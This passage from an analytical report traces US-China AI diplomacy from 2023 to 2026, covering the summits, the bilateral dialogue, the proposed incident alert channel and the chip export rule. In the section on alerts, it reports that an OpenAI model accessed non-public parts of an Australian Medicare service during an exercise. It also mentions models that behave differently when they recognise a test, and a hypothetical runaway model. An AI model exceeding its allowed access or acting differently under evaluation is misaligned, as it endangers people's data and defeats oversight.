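Governments also discuss military AI at a series of summits outside the UN. The United States and China both endorsed the text of the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the text of the second, held in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, held in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a nonbinding declaration, but the United States and China declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because each wanted responsible limits but feared restricting itself while its adversaries did not.

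By 2026, the United States and China agreed less in public on military AI than they had in 2023, even though they had co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on civilian AI. If co-sponsorship had made them more willing to accept restraint, that would have mattered most for military AI.

### How the talks resumed

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By July officials were planning a first session before Xi's return visit. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) lists its subjects as the risks of increasingly powerful models and the tensions caused by competition over them. On 16 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was open to discussing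 "shared risks", according to Curi and Caputo's *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, describes what Bessent put forward: each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Greer said that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen them. (The General Assembly did affect the meeting in one way. Its security cordon was about to close much of midtown, so the delegations borrowed rooms from the bank JPMorgan.)

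Beijing said very little about the meeting at first. The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and doesn't mention the American proposal. Four days later, a commerce ministry spokesman called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

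Economic officials ran the New York talks, while foreign policy and security officials had run the 2024 talks in Geneva. Neither government treated the New York talks as a continuation of the earlier ones. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department in charge, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026). Her ministry had negotiated the UN resolutions. If those negotiations had built working relationships that led to the 2026 talks, we would expect the same offices to be involved in both, but they mostly weren't.

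Discussing AI in the trade talks has advantages. The New York meeting was the eighth round of trade consultations, so the two sides were used to meeting, and a vice-premier and a treasury secretary can settle more than most diplomats. But a dispute over tariffs could also stop the AI talks, as a dispute over Taiwan stopped the climate talks in 2022.

### One agreement, two announcements

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on Friday 25 September without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that day. The two governments then announced the dialogue and the incident channel separately. The White House published its version that evening in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese version followed on Saturday.

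ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They match almost word for word, which suggests that officials had negotiated a common text. But the White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House also said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while the Chinese government said "in November 2026".

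In 2024 the two governments accepted a long shared UN description of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but two years later they used different words for AI. The difference is probably harmless, since both seem to mean the same technology. Still, it doesn't fit the idea that agreed UN wording makes later agreements easier to write.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that neither side had committed to slowing AI development. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve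 American leadership.

Exchanging notes on testing is much easier than promising to test. In the same month that they agreed to the dialogue, both governments declined to sign the 22-country declaration calling for mandatory testing before release. Comparing methods could still be valuable, because a laboratory that learned a better test from its rival would be safer without being any slower. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gave two examples of what the countries could compare at a Brookings event: how to evaluate the risk of losing control of a model, and how to test a model that may behave differently once it recognises a test.

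James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same event that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage. He thought the two sides saw the risks differently and lacked the data that such negotiations need, and he suggested discussing standards, principles and guidelines instead. Those would be soft law, like the UN resolutions, but between two governments rather than 193.

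### What would happen after an alert

The incident channel is the part of the agreement most likely to reach the third level of follow-through. It wasn't open yet when Bessent spoke. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying the two countries "are establishing" it.

A week later the governments still hadn't said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

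The staffing gap matters because Beijing doesn't always answer US calls. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart on a secure line, and China declined. If the people on the AI line need their leaders' permission to reply, the line may be least useful in the kind of crisis it was meant for.

The threshold matters because a government will often prefer to say nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government would lose 3 points by sending a warning, through embarrassment and what it reveals about its models, and 10 points if its rival discovered the unannounced incident and mistook it for an attack. A warning is then worth sending only if the chance of that mistake is above 30%. A government would probably report a runaway model that had spread to computers in the other country, but not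 one that a company had caught on its own servers, even if there was more to learn from the near miss.

Governments would warn each other more often if they lost less by doing so. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides exchange limited information about incidents and discuss ones that are already public. If this cut the loss from 3 points to 1, a government would send a warning whenever the chance of a dangerous mistake was above 10%.

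A line between two governments would also need domestic rules that make companies report incidents to them quickly, because a government can't report what it doesn't know. In June 2026, during what was meant to be an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The American government might learn of an incident like this only from the company, because it happened during the company's own exercise.

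Some people in Beijing seem to want a more demanding arrangement than the one announced. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the two sides define a major risk and agree which incidents to report, how fast, with what information and with what consequences for failing to report. It said the channel "can't stop at a verbal agreement". Consequences for failing to report would move the channel towards the fourth level, although someone would still need a way to detect unreported incidents. The account also said that a person involved in the Chinese negotiations blamed lack of time for how little the September session had covered.

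### Shenzhen and the November round

There is no public sign that the promised November round took place as a separate meeting. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) advertised a discussion on 23 November of how the two countries were "moving forward" with the dialogue and the channel. On 24 November, a photo caption in a Caixin column by Gilad Abiri (2026) still described the round as set for November. Neither government appears to have published a delegation list, an agenda or a result.

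Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Before the trip, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described a new dialogue in Shenzhen through which the two governments would share testing methods and create the alert channel. If a conversation between the presidents counts as an "exchange", the governments kept to their timetable. But they did not publicly settle any of the open questions about the channel.

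AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Bessent as saying Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement because it covers every kind of weapon.

The official Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a military agreement. In it, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Bessent may have been describing an understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish, or he may have read a specific promise into a general remark. Until China confirms it, the agreement is weaker than the one in Lima, which both governments published.

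It would also be easy to keep. A Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 already called for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and both governments could decide for themselves what makes a military action "major". The United States had refused to sign a declaration on military AI in Spain nine months earlier, but its willingness to discuss the same subject with Xi suggests that it objects partly to the forum. The administration may bargain with the one rival it considers an equal, even though it won't let a UN body or a group of smaller states set terms for its armed forces.

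### The chip rule

On Monday 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced AI chips, AsiaOne reported. The restrictions cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence.

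This could hurt Chinese developers, who would lose a way to use chips they can't import. The dialogue didn't commit either government to slow its own AI development, but Washington was now taking a step that could slow China's.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a friendly meeting, with hand-holding and a brief hug. The rule, like the chip controls of 2023, is a better guide to American priorities than the friendly words. Bessent said openly that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

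The rule is weaker evidence about the incident channel. The two governments had kept export controls out of the New York talks, so Washington broke no promise, and Xi still went ahead with the meeting. Bessent's Treasury runs the dialogue while the Commerce Department runs the controls, and he played down his earlier differences with the commerce secretary over chips. The dialogue and the controls can continue together for some time, as they did in 2024. But Chinese officials whose country has just lost access to American chips have less reason to tell Americans where a Chinese model failed, since the Americans might use the information to design the next restriction.

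### Why the two governments started talking again

AI incidents probably shaped what the two sides discussed more than they caused the talks. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold a dialogue, before the OpenAI model entered the Australian system. The September announcements came after weeks of calls by prominent people in technology and politics for stricter regulation, and the American proposal was specifically about incidents.

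Faster progress in AI fits the timing better. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited by China Daily, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones on benchmark scores by about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% by October. Benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of what models can do, but a narrower gap gives Washington more reason to care how Chinese companies test their models. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries.

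Both explanations depend on the two leaders. They met in May, September and November, with a fourth meeting due in Miami in mid-December, and they needed something to announce each time. Chan said it mattered to have a "green light from the top in China" even if the talks began modestly. But a leader can quickly lose interest, and the Chinese foreign ministry describes the dialogue as part of a wider "constructive" relationship, so it may not last if relations worsen.

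Earlier contact probably helped a little. American and Chinese experts had kept meeting unofficially, and Yuyuan Tantian spoke to participants in those meetings and to people from organisations that work in both countries. In Geneva, each government at least learned something about what the other would raise. The UN negotiations may have helped in the same way, but the offices involved and the American administration had since changed, so it is hard to tell how much could have carried over.

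| Date | What the two governments did | Level | Did an official link it to the 2024 resolutions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | 2, but only once | No; the leaders had arranged them in 2023 |
| November 2024 | Nuclear statement in Lima | 1 | Yes, the White House, in a sentence on AI safety in general |
| May 2026 | Agreement to hold a dialogue | 1 | Apparently not |
| September 2026 | New York talks | 2 | Apparently not |
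| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel announced | 2, with a promise of 3 | Apparently not |
| November 2026 | Military understanding that Bessent described | 1, on the American account alone | Apparently not |

US-Chinese cooperation on AI has moved in opposite directions inside and outside the UN. In 2024 the two governments co-sponsored each other's resolutions, then let their bilateral talks lapse. In 2026 the United States voted against UN texts on AI while setting up the most ambitious bilateral arrangement so far. If the resolutions had been driving cooperation, we would expect it to rise and fall together in both settings.

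American officials had a reason not to mention the resolutions in 2026, because their administration had rejected much of the UN's work on AI and revoked the order behind the American-led text. Chinese officials had no such reason. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports that on 28 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the bilateral dialogue marked a shift in China's position on global AI governance. Guo could have replied that the two countries had backed each other's resolutions and were now building on them. He said that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Neither account of his answer mentions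 the resolutions, including the one China had led.
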